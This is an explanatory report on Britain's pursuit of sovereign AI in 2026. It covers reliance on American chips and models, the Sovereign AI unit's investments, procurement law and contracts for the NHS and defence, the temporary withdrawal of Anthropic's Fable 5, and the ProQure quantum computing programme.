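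Her definition is mainly about commercial success, which doesn't guarantee secure access. Britain could sell AI chips worldwide and still lose its best language model if an American company withdrew it. Narayan came closer to the usual meaning in June 2026. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) reports that he defined sovereignty as having enough leverage to make your own choices about the technologies that matter. One way to measure sovereignty would be to estimate how long hospitals, banks and power networks could keep working if a particular foreign supplier cut them off.

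### What Britain owns and what it rents

Britain's position varies between the layers of the technology:

| Layer | What Britain has | What it buys or rents from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designers such as Arm, Fractile and OLIX; specialist materials and light-based components | Most of the chips that train and run large models |
| Data centres | Public supercomputers; some private British operators | Much of its commercial cloud computing |
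| Models | Research expertise; specialised models; a coding model in development | The leading general-purpose models |
| Applications | Many start-ups, including Wayve in self-driving cars | Popular chatbots and office software; the models inside many British products |
| Data | NHS records and the collections of public institutions | Much of the cloud storage and software that handles data |

Reeves named DeepMind, Wayve and Arm as British-born companies to be proud of, but Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and the Japanese company SoftBank bought Arm in 2016. Britain keeps many of the jobs and much of the expertise, but the foreign owners decide what the companies sell and to whom.

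The public supercomputers also rely on American hardware. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,400 Nvidia superchips, and Dell built Zenith in Cambridge with AMD. But this dependence is less urgent than relying on American models and cloud services. Isambard-AI could keep running for years if the US stopped selling chips to Britain, while a chatbot on an American company's servers could stop within the hour if the company cut off access.

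Applications and data can depend on foreign suppliers in less obvious ways. A British company's legal research tool stops working if the American model it relies on becomes unavailable. A hospital legally controls its patient records but may be unable to open them if its cloud supplier suspends the service. Hazell reports that the public sector still relies heavily on US-owned technology.

Building more data centres in Britain would help only if Britain could also control who used them in an emergency. In October 2026 Healey announced a Data Centre Covenant, a set of tests for new sites, including their contribution to local communities and the British economy. The government would also support the capacity needed for technological sovereignty, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt announces new Data Centre Covenant*. One of the five parts of HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026)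 is about strengthening Britain's security. Healey also promised faster electricity connections, but the day after the Budget Koopman (2026) reported in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* that projects were stalling in the planning system.

### The Sovereign AI unit

The Sovereign AI unit works like a venture capital fund with some extra state powers. It buys shares in young companies on market terms, investing up to £10 million at an early stage, according to Sovereign AI. It also offers start-ups free time on the national supercomputers, up to 1 million GPU hours each. GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing, and the maximum is enough to run about 114 of them continuously for a year.

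A company can also get up to ten free visas for researchers, decided within a working day, according to Bristows' *State capital meets supercomputing*. The unit can help with regulation, access to data and government contracts. Some companies give the unit a right of first refusal on future investments in return for computing time, the UK government said at the launch. The state can then buy shares if the company does well.

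Demand for GPU time far exceeded supply. By June the unit had received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours, and it doubled the computing time available to start-ups, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply 67 million hours, even if it did nothing else.

The unit had made three equity investments by 9 June. OLIX became the fifth on 30 July and brought the number of companies with any kind of support to 11, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*. With three more in November, the unit has bought shares in at least eight companies, including these:

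| Company | What it is developing | Announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Callosum | Software that lets AI models work together across different types of chip | April |
| OLIX | Chips for running AI models | 30 July |
| Potential Sciences | AI that uses the laws of physics to help design medicines | 5 November |
| Fractile | Faster AI chips that use less energy | 11 November |
| Agon | Simulated battlefields for training and testing military AI | 23 November |

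Potential Sciences received both money and supercomputer time, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026). Hazell also names three early recipients of support: Ineffable Intelligence, Cursive, and Cosine, which is training a coding model.

The state's stakes may be very small. Fractile raised over £500 million at a valuation of more than £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). If the Sovereign AI unit kept to its £10 million limit for early-stage investments, it provided at most 2% of that money and owns no more than about 0.2% of the company. The British Business Bank invested separately. CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company, also invested.

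A shareholder with a 0.2% stake cannot stop a sale to a foreign buyer, so ministers would have to use their legal powers to block takeovers on national security grounds. The unit doesn't require British ownership. The government counts a start-up as anchored in the UK if its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large proportion of its staff are based there.

Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that Healey used the October Budget to promise an approach to AI built on "security and sovereignty" and an extra £60 million for the unit. That would raise the unit's funding to £560 million, enough for 56 investments of the maximum size if it spent the money on nothing else. A month later, however, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) put the Budget increase at £140 million. The larger figure may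 include money from another part of the Budget, but neither announcement explains the difference. The unit is also expanding into AI for robots, factories and other physical systems.

### The AI hardware plan

The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published on 8 June, is the UK government's largest programme for reducing dependence on foreign chips. It puts over £1.1 billion of public and private money into AI hardware. About two-thirds of this, £750 million, is for a new national supercomputer due to start operating in 2030. The rest includes up to £150 million for a venture fund run by the American firm Playground Global, £120 million for developing and testing new hardware, and £80 million for skills.

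The supercomputer will combine several types of chip, so that researchers can compare them on real work. Of the £750 million, £400 million is for specialised chips, with the state acting as an early customer. The government will spend it in two stages:

1. It promises £150 million for new inference chips, which run finished AI models rather than train them. This is an advance market commitment, a buyer's promise to purchase a product that does not yet exist if someone makes it to a stated standard. The government planned to award the money in summer 2026.
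2. It spends a further £250 million on other specialised chips as the most promising designs mature.

An advance market commitment can help chip start-ups attract investment. A start-up has to spend heavily on a design before it can sell anything, and investors may doubt that anyone will buy the result. If the government has promised to buy chips that reach a certain speed, the company can show investors a likely customer. Taxpayers do not pay for the chips if nobody meets the standard.

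British companies still have to win the orders. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* describes them as "well placed to compete", but Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* notes that much of the plan's budget may go to foreign companies. Joost Verbek of Oriole, a British AI hardware company, nevertheless welcomed the government's new role as a customer as well as an investor. British-designed chips would also probably have to be made abroad, because Britain has no factory that can make the most advanced chips. The government accepts this kind of dependence, saying in the plan that Britain will not "replicate every part of global supply chains".

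A separate £750 million public supercomputer in Edinburgh will replace ARCHER2, which scientists use for many kinds of research. Zenith, a £36 million upgrade of an older public machine in Cambridge, opened in June and is about six times as powerful as its predecessor.

These machines mainly serve researchers and start-ups. They could also support essential services if Britain lost access to American clouds, but only if the government had already chosen which services to move and tested suitable software.

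### The conflict with fast adoption

The strategy's aims conflict for the following reasons:

1. The government wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country.
2. Most organisations can adopt AI fastest by buying good tools that already exist.
3. American companies sell most of those tools, or the models and cloud services behind them.
4. The more an organisation builds a tool into its work, the harder the tool is to replace.
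5. Fast adoption therefore makes Britain more dependent on American companies, and on the US government, which can restrict what they sell.

How much Britain's reliance on foreign AI matters depends mostly on how hard it is for organisations to switch suppliers. An insurer that has redesigned its claims department around one model cannot switch as quickly as someone who uses a chatbot to shorten emails. Most British use of AI is still shallow, so few organisations are tied to a supplier yet. But the large productivity gains are likely to come from redesigning work around AI, which also creates the most dependence.

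A firm that refuses American AI because it might later lose access gives up the benefits immediately, so dependence is not always a reason to avoid a product. The danger is greatest where losing the tool would leave an organisation worse off than if it had never adopted it, for example because the staff who used to do the work have left.

Officials are pursuing both aims. In the same week as the hardware plan, Oliver Ilott, a senior DSIT official, said he wanted Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy overseas models, according to Hazell. Ilott argued that investments such as the hardware plan would earn Britain international influence.

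### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026, British users lost access to Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful AI model on general sale. Anthropic had released it on 9 June. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

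Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique had revealed only minor software flaws that other models could also find. The US later lifted the controls, and customers regained access on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Hazell, who works at the centre that runs Isambard-AI, said the shutdown alone made the entire case for sovereign AI, because "someone else holds the off switch". The Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat said Britain could not "continue like this and remain sovereign", The Stack reported. The Labour MP Al Carns argued that Britain needed its own cutting-edge AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

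The immediate damage to Britain was probably small. Fable 5 had been on general release for only three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, as Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) points out. Carns said British hospitals had been piloting the model, but a hospital can usually pause a pilot without disrupting care. The same order would do far more harm if hospitals relied on the model to manage appointments.

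The shutdown also showed how little influence Britain had. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but the order made no exception for British users. *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the UK and the EU lobbied for exemptions. Mythos 5 came back first for a group of American organisations.

A future ban could last longer. In June, American customers lost access to the models too, which presumably put pressure on the US government to lift the controls. If AI companies can reliably check nationality in future, they could comply with a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, and fewer American voters and businesses would have a reason to object.

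### Ways to limit the dependence

The government's main answer to this dependence is to gain leverage from the fields where Britain is strong. When the unit invested in OLIX, Narayan said that "Countries that build chips will build leverage". This would work only if American companies needed a British product they could not easily replace and the British government could withhold it. OLIX and Fractile are still developing their chips, so they do not yet provide much leverage.

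Export licences could give ministers more control over such a product than a small shareholding would. But refusing a licence would also hurt the British company, which might move abroad, and the US, whose economy is much larger than Britain's, could retaliate. This leverage is therefore more useful for discouraging a long dispute than for restoring access to a model within days.

Contracts with several suppliers are a quicker protection. After the shutdown, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said countries would be at fault if they failed to "build out and diversify". A British software company that had prepared for the loss of Fable 5 could have moved its work to another Anthropic model or to one from OpenAI. A second cloud contract would not have kept Fable 5 available, because the model also disappeared from the major cloud services. Using several American suppliers would be no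 safer than using one if the US restricted all its leading AI companies at once.

Openly downloadable models offer better protection against a sudden cut-off. A bank that stores a copy on its own computers can keep using it even if the developer withdraws it or goes bankrupt, but the bank must pay for the computers and the staff to maintain them, and it may get no further updates. The best downloadable models come from China, which makes them a difficult choice for defence or other sensitive work, and they trail the best American models by some months. For many organisations, a downloadable model makes more sense as a tested backup than as a replacement for their main tool.

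Britain could also develop its own models. Cosine's coding model, Lumen Sovereign, was due in late 2026, and BT, Lloyds, NatWest and BAE Systems are among the institutions helping to shape it. It could give British programmers an alternative if they lost access to an American tool, but only if Cosine can afford to keep improving it, because a model that is competitive at launch can fall well behind within a year.

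An alliance with Europe would give Britain more bargaining power, since an American company would lose far more business if the UK and the EU both shut it out. The UK and the EU had the same interest in restoring access to Fable 5. But Europe hosts only about 5% of the world's data centres, according to Hazell, so it has little spare computing power to share in an emergency. Buying from French or German suppliers would reduce dependence on the US but create some dependence on France or Germany.

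The government continues to make agreements with American companies. At London Tech Week in June, AMD promised to invest up to £2 billion in Britain over five years. In October HM Treasury said Healey's AI package "cuts UK dependence on other countries", and in the same announcement it welcomed the model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for the new biosecurity laboratory. The laboratory has good reason to want the most capable models, and using two suppliers protects it if one fails. But both suppliers are subject to American export controls, which the US government could easily decide to use in biosecurity. To be sure of continuing its work, the laboratory would need a backup model it could run on computers in Britain.

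## Buying British AI for the NHS and the armed forces

The government can also support British AI companies by buying from them. Public bodies spend around £400 billion a year on goods and services, according to the Economics Observatory's *Is public procurement the missing lever for UK industrial strategy?* The Industrial Strategy Advisory Council, whose independent experts advise ministers, gives a lower total of £283 billion for 2024 in *Unlocking the potential of disruptive businesses to boost growth in the UK* (2026). Even the lower figure is more than 500 times the £500 million that Reeves gave the Sovereign AI unit.

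Reeves said in the Mais lecture that she wanted public purchasing to become "a launchpad for scale-ups", or fast-growing young companies, and that the government would no longer be "agnostic about where things are made and who makes them". She promised guidance on how departments should use national security exemptions in critical sectors, including AI. Shortly before the lecture, Eastern Eye's *UK government pushes NHS and defence to buy British AI tech* reported that ministers planned to encourage the NHS and the Ministry of Defence in particular to buy more British technology.

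On 26 March the Cabinet Office named AI, steel, shipbuilding and energy infrastructure as critical to national security, according to Digital Watch's *National security rules to prioritise UK contracts in AI, steel and shipbuilding*. In May Reeves urged other ministers to give British firms contracts in these sectors. She was reportedly worried about cases involving ships, a naval base and Chinese wind turbines, judging by AJ Bell's *Reeves urges ministers to award UK firms contracts in four key sectors*. The promised guidance followed on 19 June.

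The UK government's *Government procurement to prioritise national security* reports a £5 billion "surge" in new contracts for British-founded firms since March. The figure is weak evidence that the policy was working, because it is not specific to AI and departments had barely had time to apply the guidance. A British-founded firm can also have a foreign owner, as DeepMind does.

### What the law allows

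The Procurement Act 2023 governs most public purchasing outside Scotland. It normally requires competition but lets buyers weigh wider public benefits alongside price. Section 90 forbids them to discriminate against suppliers from countries that have a relevant trade agreement with the UK.

The most important of these is the World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement, whose members include the US, the EU, Japan and Canada, but not China. The UK–EU trade agreement builds on the same rules and protects EU-owned companies established in Britain, even on some contracts too small for the WTO agreement to cover. A department therefore cannot prefer a British AI company to an American or German one simply because it is British.

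The Act does let a buyer exempt a contract from some or all of its rules "in the interests of national security", which it leaves undefined. But section 90 still applies to exempt contracts, so the buyer also needs an exception in the trade agreements. The UK government's *Guidance to Procurement Policy Note 025* (2026) sets out roughly this procedure:

1. The department checks whether the purchase is within the policy. For AI, this means spending at least £5 million on AI hardware, AI in essential services such as health or energy, or AI that handles sensitive or personal data.
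2. It consults the official lead for AI purchases, originally at DSIT.
3. It identifies a specific national security reason for the exemption. It cannot use the exemption to gain an economic advantage for itself.
4. It checks which trade agreements apply. To use the WTO agreement's security exception, it must show that its action is necessary to protect an essential security interest, and that the purchase is indispensable for national security or defence. It should first have considered measures that restrict trade less.
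5. It records its reasons at the time of the decision.

The fourth step contains the hardest requirement. The guidance defines national security in British law broadly, including economic security, but says that essential security interests in trade agreements usually mean basic functions of the state, such as defending its territory and keeping public order. The economist Mazzucato writes in *‘Buy British’ isn’t enough* that invoking national security helps Britain get around the WTO's rules. This works only for purchases that meet the narrower definition in trade agreements.

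The guidance applies to central departments, their agencies and other national public bodies. Individual NHS trusts, which run most hospitals, appear to be outside it, though they can choose to follow it. Because of its £5 million threshold, the guidance mainly affects large contracts, which start-ups are least able to carry out.

A separate exemption covers research and development. DSIT used it for up to eight identical contracts in its *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*. The exemption suits a department that wants several companies to develop and test a product, but it does not cover buying the finished product for every school.

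### A hospital system and a battlefield system

Suppose a national NHS body wants to spend £8 million on an AI system that schedules operations, and a British start-up and an American company both bid. The policy covers the purchase because it concerns health, involves patient data and costs more than £5 million. But the NHS would struggle to justify excluding the American company, because a failure of the system wouldn't threaten the basic functions of the state. Staff would have to schedule operations by hand and some patients would wait longer, which would be serious for them.

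The NHS could also reduce the risk in ways that restrict trade less. It could require the supplier to keep the data in Britain, store it in a format that competitors can use, and help hospitals prepare a manual backup. It could lawfully improve the start-up's chances by splitting the contract into smaller parts or dropping a requirement for high turnover, if the same terms applied to every bidder.

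The Ministry of Defence might want software that combines drone footage, radar and the positions of troops to show commanders where the enemy is. If a foreign government forced the supplier to withdraw the software during a war, British soldiers could die. Keeping the data in Britain would not solve this, because the army might still need the supplier to repair the software or adapt it to new enemy tactics. The ministry would probably be justified in accepting only suppliers based in Britain.

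Even then, it would have to consider alternatives. If the army could run and modify the software itself, a company from an allied country might be safe enough. According to the guidance, suppliers from close trading partners are expected to remain important, partly because allied forces need equipment that works together.

In June 2026 Defence Online reported that Healey, then defence secretary, was already preparing to use the exemption in defence to direct billions of pounds of extra spending to British-based businesses.

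### Why start-ups lose and pilots stall

The Ministry of Defence spent £31.9 billion directly with suppliers in 2024–25, and only 4% of its direct spending goes to small and medium-sized firms, according to the Industrial Strategy Advisory Council. That is about £1.3 billion a year. Some of the other 96% also stays in Britain, since many of the ministry's large suppliers are British, and small firms can earn money as their subcontractors. But the market is hard to enter. Eight of the ten largest recipients were also in the top ten nine years earlier.

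Labrys, a British defence technology company, raised $20 million from investors in May 2025. It later said that a public buyer had disqualified it from a tender because its turnover was too low, even though it had offered extra bank guarantees. A minimum turnover requirement helps protect the buyer from a supplier going bankrupt, but it excludes almost any company that has raised money to build a product and has only just begun to sell it.

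Companies that reach a pilot often get no further. The council describes how this happens in defence. A small team tests a product and likes it, but has neither the budget nor the authority to buy it for everyone. The company then has to find another part of the ministry with money and pass many of the same checks again. Meanwhile it has to pay its staff, and its investors may lose patience.

The Economics Observatory finds the same problem across the public sector, where organisations often do not copy each other's successful pilots. The British company Transreport is an exception. The Department for Transport ran a competition to make it easier for disabled and older passengers to book assistance on trains, without specifying the solution. Transreport used the funding to build a prototype, won a first contract, and eventually supplied every train company in Great Britain.

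An AI company selling to hospitals may find this harder to repeat. NHS England's programme for a shared data platform alone covers up to 240 organisations, and a product that works with one hospital's records may need changes to work with another's.

The law is only part of the difficulty. In 2024–25, 45% of the core Ministry of Defence's contract payments were for contracts awarded without competition, so its officials already had ways to choose a supplier directly. Both the council and the Economics Observatory blame cautious habits and a lack of commercial skills more than the law. Officials may also think a familiar supplier is safer, since they are more likely to be criticised for a start-up's failure. If that does not change, wider use of the security exemption could simply give more work to large British defence companies.

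Since April 2026 the ministry has tried to speed up purchases of software and AI by sending them through a "fast lane" that takes three months, compared with a previous average of 6.5 years, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. The old average may include equipment much more complicated than software, which would exaggerate the improvement. In June founders and investors were still complaining about slow purchasing, Coulter reported for Sifted, a news site about start-ups.

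There appears to be no published total for NHS spending on AI from British companies. The NHS spends about £10 billion a year on medical technology of all kinds and used to choose it mainly on cost, according to the UK government's *NHS to invest in pioneering tech to drive down waiting lists*. Under new guidelines, buyers should consider how well a product works for patients and whether it shortens waiting lists. That could help a start-up whose product costs more but saves doctors' time.

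### The Sovereign AI procurement scheme

On 31 August Healey launched a £100 million scheme that addresses several of these barriers. The Sovereign AI unit runs it, and pays start-ups and other small firms to develop AI for a public body and test it in real conditions. The first four competitions were:

| Competition | Public partner | What companies develop | Awards announced by 2 December |
|---|---|---|---|
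| NHS productivity | Department of Health and Social Care | AI that automates work, coordinates care or supports decisions | None |
| Computing efficiency | DBIST and the research agency ARIA | Hardware or software that gets more out of public AI computers | Doubleword, £2 million |
| Defence integration | Ministry of Defence | AI that works across military systems, including in combat | Arondite, £3.1 million |
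| Security of AI agents | National Cyber Security Centre | Ways to assess and reduce the risks of using agents | None |

Contracts range from £250,000 to £10 million, and the unit expects most to be worth £1 million to £3 million, according to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026). Applicants need no minimum turnover or cash reserve, so a company in Labrys's position could apply. Companies can receive money upfront if they would otherwise struggle to pay for the work.

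Suppliers also keep the intellectual property. If a start-up develops software to coordinate hospital discharges, for example, it can sell the same software to other hospitals in Britain and abroad. But the NHS may later have to pay for a product whose development it funded, unless the contract gives it a discount or a right to use the software.

The scheme is open to UK-registered companies that develop AI in Britain, according to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*. These criteria apparently do not exclude a small company with foreign owners. The government has not said which legal route it uses, but the research and development exemption would fit, because the scheme pays only for work done before a product goes into wider use.

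By December the scheme had grown to £180 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). The extra £80 million matches the gap between the two figures ministers gave for the unit's increase in the October Budget, so the larger figure probably includes this scheme's expansion.

Arondite's contract will let the armed forces replace one AI model with another without changing the systems underneath. If an American company had to withdraw a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, the forces could switch to another supplier's. Arondite will work with Taskforce RAID, a unit set up in June to bring AI into military use quickly.

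Doubleword has 18 months to give the government access to openly downloadable models running on computers in Britain. It aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. The contract should reduce reliance on foreign computing services, although the models may well come from abroad.

The two contracts are worth £5.1 million, about 3% of the scheme. At the expected size, the full £180 million would pay for 60 to 180 contracts. A second round was due to open on 7 December (Wraight, 2026, *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*).

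Both winners had already worked with the public sector. The Royal Navy and two army and commando formations already used Arondite's software, and Doubleword had worked on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. Their success does not show that the scheme can bring in companies that have never sold to government, though both may have been the best applicants. The scheme also does not guarantee a larger order after a successful test, so its value will depend on whether departments set aside money to buy the products that work.

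### The Palantir contract

The NHS's best-known contract with a foreign technology company shows how slowly a public body can change supplier. The American company Palantir runs the Federated Data Platform, which links patient and hospital data across NHS organisations. NHS England awarded the contract in 2023, and it is worth up to £330 million over seven years, or about £47 million a year. Campaigners, health workers and MPs have objected to the views of Palantir's founders and to the risk that the NHS will come to depend on one supplier.

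The NHS had committed to only three years of its contract with Palantir, until March 2027, with options to continue until 2031, according to NHS England's *Contract explainer*. On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith announced that the contract would be extended to 2029 and then end. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*).

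Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) welcomed the decision and said the government was looking for British firms to replace Palantir. Ministers want more room for British technology, but foreign companies will also be able to bid, and Frith did not say whether Palantir would be among them. Trade law gives the government good reason to keep the competition open. The security case for buying British is stronger here than for a scheduling tool, because the platform holds data from many hospitals, but the NHS could address much of the risk by requiring open standards and an easy way to move the data.

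The government plans to start the formal process of choosing a new supplier in the second half of 2027 and expects it to take 18 months. If the process starts after September 2027, it will not finish before Palantir's contract ends in March 2029. Even a September start would leave no time to move hospitals to a new system, so the NHS might need to extend the contract again.

It is also unclear how much the platform has achieved. NHS England has said it cannot attribute reported improvements to the platform because it did not account for other possible causes, according to Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform*. The government has acknowledged that some trusts have better tools of their own. An independent review led by Imperial College London is due to finish in 2029, probably too late to influence the choice of replacement.

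### The case against preference

Excluding foreign bidders can raise prices. Suppose an American company would supply a hospital with a system for £5 million. If the only British bidder knows the hospital must buy British, it has little reason to match that price. If it charges £6 million, the hospital has £1 million less for staff or equipment. The British product may also be worse, and a company with a guaranteed customer has less reason to improve it.

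Other countries could respond in kind. British defence exports reached a record £20 billion in 2025, and much of that depends on foreign governments being willing to buy from Britain. Arondite plans to open an office in Oslo and invest £35 million over five years. It would struggle more to win work there if Norway reserved military AI for Norwegian companies.

The government replies that it has not adopted a general preference, since departments must justify each exemption and respect trade agreements. It also argues that the lowest price can leave out the risk of depending on a supplier that might fail or withdraw. That argument is convincing for the battlefield system, where losing access could be disastrous. It is harder to apply to ordinary office software, because a department can justify almost any extra cost if it assumes a serious enough future crisis. An exemption can also remove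 the usual transparency rules, making it hard for outsiders to check whether security was the real reason.

The evidence for buying new products is stronger than the evidence for excluding foreign ones. Studies cited by the Economics Observatory find that public purchasing can increase companies' research and innovation, often by more than comparable subsidies, though badly designed tenders can have the opposite effect. A first public contract also helps a young company attract other customers and investors. These findings support the Sovereign AI scheme and simpler rules for small bidders more than they support the security exemption.

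Preferring British suppliers could also slow AI adoption in the public sector. The delay may be worth it for a military system that Britain must be able to control, but a hospital that waits two years for a British start-up to finish its rota software gains little and has to keep doing the work by hand in the meantime.

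## Quantum computers: the £1 billion purchase and the £212 billion forecast

The government's largest promise to buy new technology is for quantum computers, which are still too small and error-prone for most commercial work. Under its ProQure programme, it plans to spend up to £1 billion on large machines after 2030. Ministers support the plan by citing a forecast that quantum technology could add £212 billion to the economy and create 100,000 jobs.

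### What a quantum computer does

Each bit in an ordinary computer is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, called a superposition, until someone measures them. Engineers make qubits from single charged atoms (trapped ions), electrons in silicon, particles of light or superconducting circuits.

Physicists describe a qubit with two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. The square of each amplitude is the probability of measuring that value. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative. Two qubits need four amplitudes, and each extra qubit doubles the number, so 50 qubits need about a quadrillion.

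In March the UK government said that a quantum system "explores thousands of potential answers at once". By December ministers were instead describing "dozens of possible solutions", in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Britain's quantum pioneers backed to kickstart new era of reindustrialisation* (2026). Both descriptions are misleading because, although a quantum computer can hold a superposition of a million possible answers, a measurement produces only one of them. If all the answers are equally likely, the result is no better than a random guess.

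The program therefore has to use interference to make the right answer more likely before anyone measures the qubits. Suppose a calculation can reach a wrong answer by two routes, with amplitudes of 0.5 and −0.5. The amplitudes add up to zero, so the machine never gives that answer. If the two routes to the right answer both have an amplitude of 0.5, their amplitudes add up to 1, and the machine gives that answer every time. It is hard to make the wrong answers cancel out without knowing in advance which ones are wrong, and researchers can do this only for certain kinds of problem.

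Searching a list shows the limits of quantum computers. To find one record among a million in no particular order, an ordinary computer checks about 500,000 on average. The best quantum method takes about 800 steps, whereas a machine that tried every answer at once would need only one. Each step is also much slower on a quantum computer, so in practice the advantage can disappear.

The strongest case for quantum computers is in simulating molecules and materials. Electrons follow quantum rules, and ordinary computers can often only approximate their behaviour. A chemist might use a quantum computer to calculate how well a new catalyst would work before making it. Quantum computers should also be far better than ordinary ones at finding the factors of very large numbers, which would let them break much of the encryption in use today.

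The government also suggests, less convincingly, that quantum computers could make the electricity grid more efficient and help predict spikes in demand. Ordinary computers already handle such problems fairly well, and the known quantum methods offer smaller or less certain gains. Quantum computers would have no advantage for payroll or word processing.

### The hardware in late 2026

Errors are the main obstacle. A little heat or vibration can disturb a qubit before the calculation finishes. Error correction deals with this by spreading the information in one reliable "logical" qubit across several physical ones. The machine repeatedly checks whether groups of qubits are consistent with one another and uses any mismatch to locate the probable error. It cannot keep backup copies because an unknown quantum state is impossible to copy, and reading the state directly would destroy the superposition.

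In November 2026 IBM and the University of Chicago reported a calculation with 70 logical qubits. According to *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026), it took 15 minutes and was beyond the practical reach of ordinary supercomputers. Error correction reduced the error rate to about a tenth of the physical qubits' rate. The answer has no commercial use; the researchers chose the task because it is hard for ordinary computers.

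The same month, Quantinuum, an Anglo-American company, achieved a record-low failure rate of 0.0005% on its Helios processor (Hughes, 2026, *'A new record in quantum error correction'*). If that rate is per operation, the machine would fail about once in 200,000 operations. Helios has 98 physical qubits, and Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories in the US said a scaled-up version could be reliable enough for useful work with "less than a million".

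The National Quantum Computing Centre, a public laboratory, measures progress by how many operations a machine can reliably perform in one calculation. Its milestones for Britain are 1 million operations by 2030, 1 billion by 2033 and 1 trillion by 2035, according to its *The UK has thrown down the gauntlet on quantum*. The IBM experiment used 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 of another demanding type. Together, these are about 1/350 of the 2030 milestone, although the comparison is rough because the count leaves out simpler operations.

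Foreign companies may reach these milestones before British companies do. In 2025 IBM said it would build a machine by 2029 that could run 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits. If IBM meets that target, its machine will run 100 times as many operations as Britain's 2030 milestone requires, a year earlier. But even 200 logical qubits is well short of the thousands or millions that Rojas says most experts expect general-purpose machines to need.

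### How ProQure works

ProQure starts with research contracts and ends with a purchase. The Innovate UK rules and the government's announcements set out these steps:

1. **Proposals.** Companies applied between March and May 2026 with a design, a business plan and a route to a larger machine. Assessors interviewed the best applicants in July and August.
2. **Prototypes.** Each winner receives up to £14 million to develop its technology over 18 to 24 months. It has to provide a working test machine, or testbed, at least three months before the end.
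3. **Evaluation.** Independent experts run programs on the testbeds and check the companies' claims. The NQCC and the National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement, work with UKRI on the programme.
4. **Larger prototypes.** Companies that pass can apply for a second contract of up to £75 million, to build a complete machine that can solve practical problems.
5. **Orders.** The government holds a separate procurement after 2030, with a budget of up to £1 billion.

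Taking part in the early phases does not guarantee a company a place in the final procurement. Innovate UK pays companies quarterly in arrears for completed milestones, covering costs but no profit. Companies keep their intellectual property but give the funder some free licences to use it.

Five second-phase contracts at the maximum value would cost £375 million. With the first phase, the total would be about £515 million, roughly the whole of the "over £500 million" research budget that the government has set aside for quantum computing until 2030.

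The programme is running behind schedule. Innovate UK planned to award contracts on 17 September and start projects from 1 October. The government announced the winners on 5 December, subject to final contracts, according to EconoTimes' *UK Selects Quantinuum to Develop and Operate Trapped-Ion Quantum Testbed* (2026). The delay is not yet serious, because a company that starts in January 2027 will have 21 months to finish by the September 2028 deadline.

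Eleven companies will share more than £140 million, an average of about £13 million each. Innovate UK had expected to choose at most ten. The government does not appear to have published the number of applicants, so it is hard to tell how competitive the contest was. The winners include:

- Aegiq, in Sheffield, which is developing a computer that uses light.
- ORCA, another maker of light-based machines, which will connect its system to Britain's supercomputer network.
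- Quantum Motion, in London, which uses silicon and plans to study new materials and better batteries.
- Diraq, which is setting up a testbed for research on error correction, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Government backs 11 quantum firms with £140m investment*.
- Quantinuum, which uses trapped ions and will work with two Cambridge companies, Nu Quantum on networking and Riverlane on error correction.

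### Why promise to buy something that does not exist

A promise to buy, like the government's commitment on AI chips, can make a risky design worth developing. Suppose a start-up has to spend £100 million on a design with a one in four chance of working. To justify the investment, it must expect a profit of more than £400 million on sales if the design works. A grant would lower its costs, while a promised order would raise its expected sales. Economists call these "push" and "pull" funding.

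The promise has to be believable because, once a company has developed a machine, a government that is its only large customer can refuse to pay more than the cost of building one. The company would then never recover its research spending, and if it expects this, it may not invest at all. An advance market commitment addresses the problem by setting the terms beforehand in a binding agreement. If the start-up thought the government had only an even chance of keeping its word, it would need the promised profit to be £800 million instead of £400 million.

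A networking company told the government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF) that an order can also attract private investors, which is especially useful while quantum technology is not ready for industrial customers.

The best-known precedent is a commitment to buy vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009 five governments, including Britain's, and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying them for poor countries. To qualify, a vaccine had to protect against the strains common in those countries. Manufacturers agreed to supply the vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and in return the donors paid an extra $3.50 on the first doses.

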